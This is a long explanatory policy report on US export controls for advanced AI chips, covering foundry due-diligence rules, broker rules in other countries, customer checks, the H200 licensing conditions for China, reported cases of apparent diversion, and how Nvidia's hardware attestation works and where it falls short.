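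The rules in force at the time relied heavily on what the customer told the foundry. One warning sign in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A customer could stay below the transistor threshold by ordering smaller dies and having another company combine them in one package. Contracts could also prevent the foundry from examining the design closely enough to discover this.

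BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, changed the starting assumption. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packager exports such a chip, the rule presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company must then meet every license requirement for 3A090.a chips unless it can overcome the presumption. The January 2025 text gave three ways to do so:

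- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip's performance is below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager approved by BIS attests to the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count is estimated by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 140 million transistors into a square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter die counts as 28 billion transistors, just under the limit. A package holding two of these dies counts as 56 billion, so the rule depends on who does the packaging and can vouch for the result.

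BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, and 24 packagers. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information to pass to BIS. Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chips as either an approved or an authorized designer.

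For each authorized designer, the foundry must complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company lacks a website and whether the order is too large for a firm of its size. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", that answer is a red flag, which it must investigate before going ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the form with the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities. It does not have to report sales to approved designers such as Nvidia.

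CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the foundry rule has two purposes, to classify chips correctly and to give the government direct oversight of chip designers and packagers. Only a few foundries can make these chips, so BIS can collect information about many designers from them. BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 additional license applications a year. Reporting would be harder to organize among resellers because there are far more of them.

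The rule's presumption also binds only foundries and packagers, which come early in the supply chain, and it does not apply to finished computers classified under 4A090. It could not have prevented the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which nobody disputed what the chips were or who had designed them.

The foundry rule's legal position became uncertain in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule had introduced the worldwide license requirement on which the foundry rule relied, and Moolenaar warned that foundries might conclude that neither rule still applied. He knew of none that had done so, and wrote that TSMC and others appeared to have followed the foundry rule throughout.

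The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster reports that it narrows the options for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The temporary category of authorized designers is also due to shrink after December 31, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that cutoff from April 13. After it, designers qualify only if they have applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension let allied designers continue without worrying about the 180-day limit.

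### Brokers of arms and brokers of chips

Brokers of weapons face much stricter rules than brokers of AI chips. Part 129 of the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) generally requires a person who arranges deals in defense articles for others to register, pay a fee and file an annual report of the deals. Some deals also need approval in advance. The rules cover Americans anywhere, foreigners in the United States, and foreign companies that Americans own or control.

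AI chips fall under the EAR, so part 129, which requires arms brokers to register, does not apply to them. A person could arrange the sale of 2,400 H100s without appearing on any government list. To charge that broker, prosecutors would have to connect him to a violation and usually prove what he knew. Failure to register as an arms broker is an offense in itself, which can be much easier to prove.

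Registration would be less useful for chips if it used part 129's definition of a broker. Many of the middlemen in known smuggling cases are foreigners working abroad for foreign companies, and that definition would not cover most of them. A register would still cover American brokers, and sellers could refuse to deal with anyone who was not on it. The burden would fall mainly on honest brokers, since a smuggler could avoid registering by posing as an ordinary reseller.

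### Rules in other countries

EU Regulation 2021/821 covers brokers of goods with both civilian and military uses. A broker based in the EU needs a license to arrange a sale of listed goods between two non-EU countries if the authorities have told the broker that the goods may be for certain weapons or military uses. A broker who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether a license is necessary. Both rules depend on such a use, so diversion to a commercial AI company in China would not necessarily trigger them. American law has no equivalent duty for chip brokers.

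Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, but its prosecutors can charge people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The case involved about $390 million worth of equipment. A false answer to a supplier's question about the end user can therefore be a crime in Singapore even if the reexport breaks only American law, but this approach does not reach buyers whom the supplier never questioned.

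On July 14, 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment. Sending a server to China through Kuala Lumpur with false papers therefore breaks both Malaysian and American law, and local customs officers have their own grounds to stop the shipment. The rule does not cover the use of chips inside Malaysia, so it would not stop a local data center from renting computing power to Chinese customers.

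Taiwan requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added Huawei and China's largest foundry, SMIC, to its list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms need government approval to ship such goods to them. Front companies can get around this list, as they do the American Entity List.

### Penalties and disclosure

The maximum criminal penalty for a willful violation is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which cuts it off from items subject to the EAR and could hurt a server maker more than any fine.

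For large shipments, the penalty limit based on the shipment's value matters most. Moolenaar's letter mentions a potential $1 billion penalty for TSMC, twice the value of the Sophgo wafers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC through South Korea, again about twice their value. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties for selling its products to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name.

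All three are established companies with assets to lose. A shell company like Hao Global can't pay a large fine, and its owners may be abroad. Penalties therefore mostly pressure the legitimate firms that supply such buyers, but those firms can often defend themselves by showing that they did not know about the violation.

BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations, though they have no general duty to do so. For a significant violation, the company sends a short notice first and a full account within 180 days. Disclosure counts in the company's favor only if BIS receives the information before the government has learned much the same facts elsewhere and opened an inquiry. Even then, the company can still be prosecuted. Deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against the company. Senior management must authorize the disclosure, so the employer gets no credit if an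 employee reports a violation to BIS without that authorization.

### What BIS can check

BIS also inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks. An official may visit the buyer before BIS approves a license, to confirm that the business exists and has a use for the goods. An official may also visit after delivery to check that the goods are there. These visits need the host government's cooperation, and they show only what is on the site that day. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used replica servers to prepare for one of these visits.

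BIS has few people for this work. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes the main known smuggling routes. That officer also handled controlled goods other than AI chips. Some of the work of writing chip rules has also moved outside BIS, which announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

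Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before but less than the $303 million the administration requested. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million, nearly twice what Congress provided for 2026. More money would pay for more inspectors and investigators, but they would still depend on sellers to notice most suspicious orders, and the EAR do not require sellers to report what they notice.

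## Checking the customer before the sale

A seller can stop a diversion most easily before shipping, while it can still refuse the order. Checks on the customer before a sale are called "know your customer" (KYC) checks, a term from banking. For most sales, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't prescribe particular checks, so each company decides how much evidence to ask for.

### One order, from inquiry to payment

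Suppose an eighteen-month-old cloud company in the Philippines orders 200 servers from an American server maker. Each server holds eight H100s, for a total of 1,600 chips. Exporting them to the Philippines doesn't by itself require a license, so BIS normally won't review the sale in advance, and the server maker has to judge for itself whether the buyer is genuine.

The server maker checks that the buyer exists by asking for its business license, finding it in the official company register, and checking its address, website and founding date. A front company usually passes these checks because it does exist. Registering a company costs little, and a register entry doesn't show whether the firm could pay for 1,600 chips or use them. Financial accounts reveal more, and would have raised doubts about Hao Global, the Texas shell company.

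The server maker then works out who owns the buyer, because it needs a license to sell to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. It checks a shareholder register and a chart that traces each holding up to a person or a final parent company. A smuggler can hide the real owner by putting the shares in a friend's or employee's name, or by adding holding companies in places that keep ownership secret. Ownership can also change just before the check. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) cites a congressional aide's account that an apparent shell company took over Megaspeed days before Nvidia reviewed it.

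Next, software compares the names of the company, its owners and its directors with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms. The software must allow for variant spellings, especially of Chinese names. A newly formed company will not be on any list, so finding no match is weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate. Comparing addresses can be more useful, because a new company may share an office with a listed one.

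The buyer also signs an end-user statement that names the final user, the installation site and the purpose. The server maker checks whether the answers fit the buyer's staff, revenue and existing business. A real-estate firm would struggle to justify a large order, but a cloud company can plausibly want almost any number of chips, and the seller can hardly verify who will rent them. If the statement is false, prosecutors may still be able to charge the person who signed it, as they did in Singapore.

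A customer's access to electricity is harder to fake than its paperwork, so it is a useful check on an order. At full load, an H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 200 of them need about 2 megawatts before cooling. The server maker can ask the data center's operator whether it has leased that much capacity to the customer. This check might have exposed the allegedly false leases in the Super Micro case. But a more careful front company could actually rent the space and show the same lease to several server makers, none of whom would know what the others had sold it.

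The seller should check that the delivery address matches the data center, and should not rely on the billing address instead. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia billed 18 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue, $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore, while shipments there came to less than 2 percent. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling by itself, but it does show that an invoice can be a poor guide to where the chips are. A front company can still pass the address check by accepting delivery at the right building and moving the servers afterwards.

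Finally, the server maker looks at who is paying. Money from an unrelated company, or from China, suggests that the customer is buying for somebody else. But if the customer is a front company and first moves the money into its own account, the server maker sees only an ordinary payment.

Most of this evidence comes from the buyer, who chooses what to show. Answers from people with nothing to gain from the sale, such as a data-center operator or an independent auditor, are more reliable. But these people can also be bribed or deceived, and they cannot know what the buyer will do next year.

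### BIS's red flags for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dated May 13, adds eleven red flags to the agency's older list for exports in general. They fall into five groups:

- **Purchase history:** The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or has received far more since then.
- **Address and online presence:** The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use, or has little or no presence online. Its address may match that of a listed party, or turn out to be a law firm, virtual office or shipping company.
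- **Location and parent:** The seller can't find out where the chips will go or where the customer's parent company is based, or the buyer is in a country that requires a license.
- **Line of business:** The party receiving the goods, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, has no evident need for many AI chips.
- **Data center and its users:** The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the hardware, or a cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

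None of the eleven concerns payment, although the older list warns about customers who offer cash for very expensive items.

The guidance also sets out seven steps for dealing with new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. A seller should check when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. It should tell the customer about the license requirements and get a signed end-user certification. It should also ask the data center to confirm in writing that the customer may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it a best practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor.

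The last step is to look more closely at data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. Ten megawatts can power about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above about 760 H100s, which need only about 1 megawatt. A seller that looks closely only at sites above 10 megawatts could therefore miss many that now come under the license rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. Asking a cloud company about its users therefore matters more than before.

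The guidance is not a regulation, so skipping a recommended step is not in itself a violation. BIS "encourages" companies to consider its suggestions and says they need not replace certifications that already work. The guidance can still count against a seller, because BIS may infer knowledge from warning signs the seller chose to ignore. The guidance also states that companies may not "self-blind" and that a customer's refusal to sign a certification may itself be a red flag. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the red flags as helping companies adapt to new knowledge requirements, which BIS announced at the same time for chips used to train AI models.

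Many honest buyers also raise red flags. Many AI companies were founded after the October 2022 controls, and a start-up may have no revenue and only a basic website. Suppose that 20 of a seller's 1,000 new customers are fronts, and that its checks flag 80 percent of the fronts and 10 percent of the honest companies. It would flag 16 fronts and 98 honest companies, and miss 4 fronts. The seller can't sensibly refuse all 114, so the value of the red flags depends on how well it investigates the companies it flags.

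### The 50 percent rule

Ownership checks would matter more if BIS reinstated its suspended 50 percent rule, also called the Affiliates Rule. The rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties.

Stakes held by different listed companies are added together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, the buyer is restricted, even though neither has a majority. Indirect ownership also counts. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the buyer is restricted. A seller who knows that a listed party owns part of the buyer, but not how much, has to find out or get a license. Screening names against a list would no longer be enough, because most restricted companies would not appear on it.

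For the most powerful AI chips, the rule overlaps with the existing license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. It would make more difference for sales to China itself, where BIS may now approve some buyers.

The suspension of November 2025 was due to end on November 9, 2026, but shortly before then the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce. The extension did not revise the rule, and the agency left the public comments on it for later rulemaking.

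As of December 2026, the rule is still on hold, and it will take effect in January unless BIS acts again. This is awkward for sellers with long delivery times, because an order accepted in December for delivery in February may need a license that it did not need when placed. A cautious seller would collect ownership percentages now, but competitors can legally skip this step.

### The conditions for selling H200s to China

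BIS's most extensive checks on chip sellers so far apply to exports to China of H200s and similar or weaker chips. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews a license application case by case only if the exporter certifies nine points or commits to certifying them before export. Otherwise, BIS presumes denial. The table groups the nine points by subject.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply | Main source of the evidence |
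|---|---|---|
| The chip | Its performance figures, and an explanation of any changes to the model since launch | The exporter, with tests by an independent laboratory |
| American supply | That the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from them | The exporter |
| Volume | That the computing power exported to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received in the same product | The exporter |
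| The buyer and use | That the sale involves no military, military-intelligence or weapons use and no listed party, including through remote access | The exporter's own checks |
| Remote users | A list of planned cloud users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places, and the buyer's procedures for screening users | The buyer |
| Trained models | That a cloud provider will not pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees | The buyer |
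| Physical security | A description of how the buyer protects the chips | The buyer |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each batch and measures the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds. The exporter then submits the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

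The volume limit still allows large sales because it counts all US shipments of the product since its launch. If US customers had received 1 million H200s, China could receive 500,000. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese companies to buy just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China was expected to make in 2026. Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, reports that the government has approved 579,868 H200s and that the Pentagon had flagged two of the buyers for military ties. The article appeared on a financial blog, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

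The rule requires independent testing of the chip but no independent inspection of the buyer. A laboratory can show that an H200 is no more powerful than the application claims, which prevents the seller from exporting a stronger chip under the same name. Testing can't establish who will use the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about that, although it promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

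Checking the buyer after delivery is even harder. Tang and Tran warn that companies can redirect chips that have reached China, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that the boundary between civilian and military use is often unclear there. American officials also have little power to demand access to a Chinese data center.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy in a January 2026 press release, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS). The case for the rule therefore depends partly on how well BIS applies those conditions.

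### An approved buyer with an empty office

BIS approved at least one company that would have been difficult to verify. The administration had cleared New Matrix, a Chinese firm, to assemble H200s into servers. The original account is a November 2026 New York Times investigation (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), which The Business Times in Singapore also published as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

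New Matrix was then 17 months old. Reporters who went to its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include the company, and a manager at the park's property agency had no record of it. There was very little about it online.

Chinese corporate records connected New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital (Mills 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*), a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

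The analysts' view is an inference, and New Matrix may have premises elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the company has received any chips. Mills, relaying The New York Times, writes that Beijing had held up large-scale imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong as of November. But New Matrix matched several of the warning signs BIS gave sellers in May 2025, including a recent founding date and little online presence, and a seller who visited its address would have had more questions.

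As an assembler, New Matrix would also have stood between the exporter and the final users, so even a thorough check of the company would not have shown where the servers would end up. The 50 percent rule might not have helped either, because a company can have "ties" to a listed fund that owns well under half of it.

Haste may have contributed. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. It is not known whether this affected the review of New Matrix. The case suggests that a license does not prove that anyone examined the buyer closely, and that sellers should check buyers themselves even when BIS has approved the sale.

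### Criticism of Nvidia's checks

Sellers have had trouble with these checks too. By early October 2026, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, defended the company's practices in an interview with two House committees on December 2.

Much of the interview concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible smuggling. An aide described its recent transfer to an apparent shell company and its lack of reported revenue. Teter replied that the review "did not find any red flags". When lawmakers asked why Nvidia could not say where its chips were, he compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers don't know where they all end up. He said he still did not know of any diversion by Megaspeed.

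The comparison is somewhat persuasive for chips already sold, since Nvidia had no general legal duty to track them. But it doesn't explain why a company with no revenue and an unclear owner passed the review before the sale. That review took place about three years ago, though, well before BIS published its red flags for AI chips. A seller today would find it much harder to call the same facts unremarkable.

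Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. Teter said he put the company on an internal "no-sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia check its Malaysian sites for compliance. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) date this to June 2025 in a joint statement about the investigation. A month earlier, Commerce had asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, so the refused visit may not have been the only reason Nvidia stopped.

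A no-sell list also has limited reach. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A company can buy Nvidia hardware from server makers and resellers, so the imports don't necessarily mean that Nvidia broke its own ban. Unless those firms also refuse the customer, one seller's refusal may only change where the customer buys. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the listing.

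The testimony of Nvidia's executives did not reassure the committees' members. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said it gave the impression that nobody at the company was in charge of export controls.

### Automating the checks

Software could do some of this work, searching company records far faster than a compliance officer can. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, July 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, proposes two checks of this kind among measures that could be ready in about a year.

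The first is an automated ownership check, in which the exporter uses a specialized platform to search corporate filings and other public information for links between the buyer and restricted companies. This search could trace several layers of owners, while a simple name check would cover only the buyer. The second compares the buyer's declared use with public evidence of its actual business. If a property firm says it will train AI models, the exporter needs an explanation before going ahead.

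BIS could carry out the checks itself, exporters could do them voluntarily or as a license condition, or independent auditors accredited by BIS could do them. No such accreditation system exists yet. Avellar favors methods that rely largely on private companies because BIS has little money and outdated technology. A check that is possible to evade can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

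The known cases give a rough idea of what the proposal could catch. Checking declared use would probably have flagged Janford, the supposed real-estate firm. An ownership search might have found New Matrix's links to the blacklisted fund, since analysts found them in Chinese corporate records. It might also have revealed Shuwei Shao's alleged tie to a military supplier. Ownership searches would be less effective against a newly formed company whose nominal owner has no recorded links to anyone on a list. They also depend on public records, which are much better in some countries than in others.

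The report suggested that cloud providers might one day run similar checks on their own customers if the EAR came to cover cloud access. The November 2026 rule has since given operators of large data centers a strong reason to do so. An operator that serves Chinese companies needs to know who their parent companies are and how much computing power they use, and it can compare what new customers declare with public records before giving them access.

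According to the report, the ownership check works before export but "cannot be used as an ongoing monitoring tool". A seller could repeat the check with every order and might then notice that a customer had new owners. The check would still not reveal whether the customer had moved last year's servers to China.

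## How a chip proves its identity

To find out whether a customer still has the chips it bought last year, a seller needs a reliable way to tell one chip from another.

### Labels and serial numbers

Manufacturers give every accelerator and server a serial number and print it on a sticker, on the box and often on the invoice. The number helps honest companies match a returned part to a sale, but it isn't secret, so anyone who has seen the sticker can print a copy. People with access to the hardware can also peel off the original. The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. An inspector who only compared stickers with a packing list could have found nothing wrong.

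Accelerators also report a serial number electronically. A replica without a working processor can't do this, so checking the electronic number is a better test than reading a sticker. But the number reaches the inspector through software on the customer's server, and a dishonest customer can change that software to return any number.

### A secret key inside the chip

Digital signatures avoid this problem. The chip holds a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A smuggler who copied every signature the chip had produced would still be unable to sign a new message.

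At the factory, Nvidia burns the secret into fuses, tiny links in the silicon that nobody can reset. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes this device identity key as unique to each chip and readable only by a security processor inside it. Some other chips store no key and instead recompute the same secret at every start by measuring small random differences between circuits that have the same design. This technique, called a physically unclonable function, leaves an attacker no stored key to read while the power is off.

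Anyone can generate a key, so a key alone doesn't show who made the chip. The maker therefore signs a certificate, a short file that links the chip's public key to the maker's name. The H100 has a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by one for the chip model and one for the "provisioner", which issues identities to individual chips. The fourth belongs to the chip. The chip uses its identity key to sign the fifth, which covers a separate attestation key for everyday checks.

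The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the secret and on which the other security checks depend. When the power comes on, the root of trust runs a small program that the factory wrote permanently into the silicon. This program measures the next piece of firmware (the chip's built-in software) before letting it run, by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. Each piece of firmware then checks the next. On the H100, the sequence runs through three security processors, and some boards add a separate controller that checks the first of them.

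An open standard called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, builds these measurements into the keys themselves. In simplified form:

attestation key = function of (secret in the chip, hash of the firmware)

If someone modifies the firmware, the chip computes a different attestation key and can no longer sign with the old one. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's attestation key as depending on its firmware in the same way. The device identity key doesn't depend on the firmware, so a seller can still recognize the chip after an ordinary update.

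### One exchange in full

Suppose the server maker has delivered the 200 servers to the new cloud company in the Philippines, and six months later wants to check one of the 1,600 H100s. The company doing the checking is called the verifier. Nvidia's chips follow an open standard for such exchanges called SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, under which the check runs roughly as follows:

1. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the customer's server. The nonce is 32 bytes long, so it has 2^256 possible values (about 10^77) and nobody can prepare the answers in advance.
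2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip fills in 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the nonce.
4. The server sends the signed report and the certificates back to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks them.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, part of the documentation for its attestation service, lists the results of these checks separately, so a verifier can see which one failed. The table shows the main ones.

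| Check | What a pass rules out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The nonce in the report matches the one sent | A recording of an earlier answer | A live answer forwarded from somewhere else |
| The signature fits the attestation key | A replica, or a report that someone altered on the way | A computer that holds a key extracted from a real chip |
| The certificates lead back to Nvidia's root | A key that a counterfeiter generated | A false certificate made with Nvidia's own stolen signing key |
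| No certificate is on the revocation list | A chip whose identity Nvidia has withdrawn | A stolen or smuggled chip that nobody has reported |
| The measurements match the expected values | Modified firmware or settings | Genuine old firmware with a known flaw |

For the third check, the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate rather than the copy from the customer's server, because a dishonest customer could supply a false root and a false chain to match.

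To check whether a certificate has been revoked, the verifier queries an online service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The sample response in the documentation is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that saves and reuses responses might accept a chip for up to a day after Nvidia revoked its certificate.

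The expected values come from signed files Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. The verifier uses the file for the version the chip reports, so an old version can still match. To exclude versions with known flaws, Nvidia has to revoke their files or the verifier has to require a newer version.

A server maker doesn't need to run these checks itself, because Nvidia offers a cloud service that examines the evidence and returns a signed result. Other companies' services can depend on it too. Intel's, for example, forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's service and issues no result if that service is unavailable.

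Repeating the exchange for all 1,600 chips should produce 1,600 different device identities, each matching one the server maker recorded at sale. An auditor who visits in person could test a random sample of servers. If one server in twenty were a replica, a sample of 60 servers would include at least one replica about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). In the Super Micro case, a much smaller sample would probably have been enough, but the auditor would have had to insist on unpacking the servers and switching them on.

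### Which chips can do this

Nvidia introduced the full exchange with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. It was part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data moving between the server's main processor and the accelerator so that the data center's operator can't read it. This mode requires a suitable Intel or AMD main processor. The newer Blackwell generation uses the same process when a single chip runs in this mode.

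For chips in ordinary use, outside confidential computing, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can check identities only on Blackwell and later generations, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. The software runs on Hopper chips, but without attestation. This leaves out some of the chips that matter most for export controls, including the H100s and H200s in the Hao Global case and the H200s that BIS now approves for China. The A100s in the Janford case are from an even older generation.

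Other designers offer comparable features, though their public descriptions are less detailed. AMD advertises secure boot and DICE-based identity for its MI350 accelerators. It also runs a public service for its server processors that issues certificates, each specific to one physical chip at one firmware level. Google (2025) lists a built-in root of trust among the features of Ironwood, one of its own AI chips. Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture* (2024) describes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for several kinds of processor, including AI chips. Outsiders can examine Caliptra's design, whereas Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. They could not establish for certain which of the H100's security processors carries out attestation.

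### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer shows that the responder holds a particular chip's key and replied after the verifier sent its nonce. If nobody has extracted the key, the responder is the chip itself, running firmware that Nvidia recognizes.

The chip's signed answer doesn't show where the chip is, who owns it or what it is being used for. The H100 in the example would produce a valid signature in Manila or Shenzhen, though a verifier could time the reply to learn more about its location. The key stays the same when the chip changes hands, so linking it to a current holder takes a registry. The measurements cover firmware and settings, so a chip training a weapons model and a chip answering questions for a bank could return identical reports.

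Even an auditor standing in front of a server can't assume that the answer came from inside it. A replica could contain a cheap computer that forwards the nonce over the internet to the real chip in China and returns its signature. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated something similar in *TEE.fail*. After breaking the protections of the server's main processor, they presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. An auditor could make forwarding much harder by disconnecting the server from every network, collecting the signed report on a laptop and checking the certificates later over a separate connection.

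### How hardware identity fails

Chip makers design these protections largely for data centers whose operators guard the building. When chips are diverted, the operator may be the smuggler, who can keep a chip in a laboratory for months. Research on confidential computing often excludes the attacks that a chip's owner is best placed to try, so it tends to understate the risk for export controls.

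Key extraction is one of these attacks. For less than $1,000, Chuang and colleagues built a device that reads the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory modules. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to recover an attestation key from an Intel processor that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for machines with no protection. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that it can't repair current processors with an update.

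That key belonged to a server's main processor. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues extracted the fused key of an Nvidia accelerator, which is probably harder to reach. An accelerator's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed memory module to tap, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. A well-funded smuggler might still try it on a few chips, because a small computer in Malaysia could use an extracted key to answer identity checks in place of an accelerator that had gone to China. The smuggler would need to extract a separate key for each missing accelerator, whereas someone who stole the maker's signing keys could create identities for any number of chips that don't exist.

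An attacker can exploit flawed firmware to undermine the checks without laboratory work. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that the signature check for AMD's microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's software, used an insecure hash. An attacker could use the flaw to load malicious code. A similar flaw early in an accelerator's startup might let the chip report normal measurements while running altered firmware. The maker can usually correct such flaws with an update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

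A technician can also take the accelerators out of a server and leave the case, power supplies and labels behind. Each accelerator's key moves with it, so an identity check would reveal the removal even if the server's label were unchanged. If the law or the seller's records treat the server as the controlled item, someone also has to record which accelerators belong in it. Network cards and the switches that connect accelerators can have their own identities, but confirming those identities doesn't show that the accelerators are still there.

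Researchers are trying to identify chips without a usable key directly from their physical differences. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognizing a chip by small differences in how long its memory takes to respond. The method needs no special hardware or certificate from the maker, and could work on consumer cards that Nvidia's attestation doesn't cover. It is less useful for chips that have already disappeared, since a verifier needs an earlier measurement for comparison.

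None of these methods works on a chip that never responds. A buyer in China can run smuggled accelerators on a private network with no outside connection, and training a model doesn't require anyone else to verify the hardware. A missing response can be a useful warning, but broken chips, spares and chips in storage don't respond either.

Honest customers can also fail the checks. Some Hopper chips can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warns that several older driver versions then report a mismatch, even though nobody has tampered with the chip. Google's *Confidential VM attestation* describes another known fault, in which a single mismatched record might cause attestation to fail. A seller who treated every failure as evidence of smuggling would accuse some customers who only needed a repair or an update.

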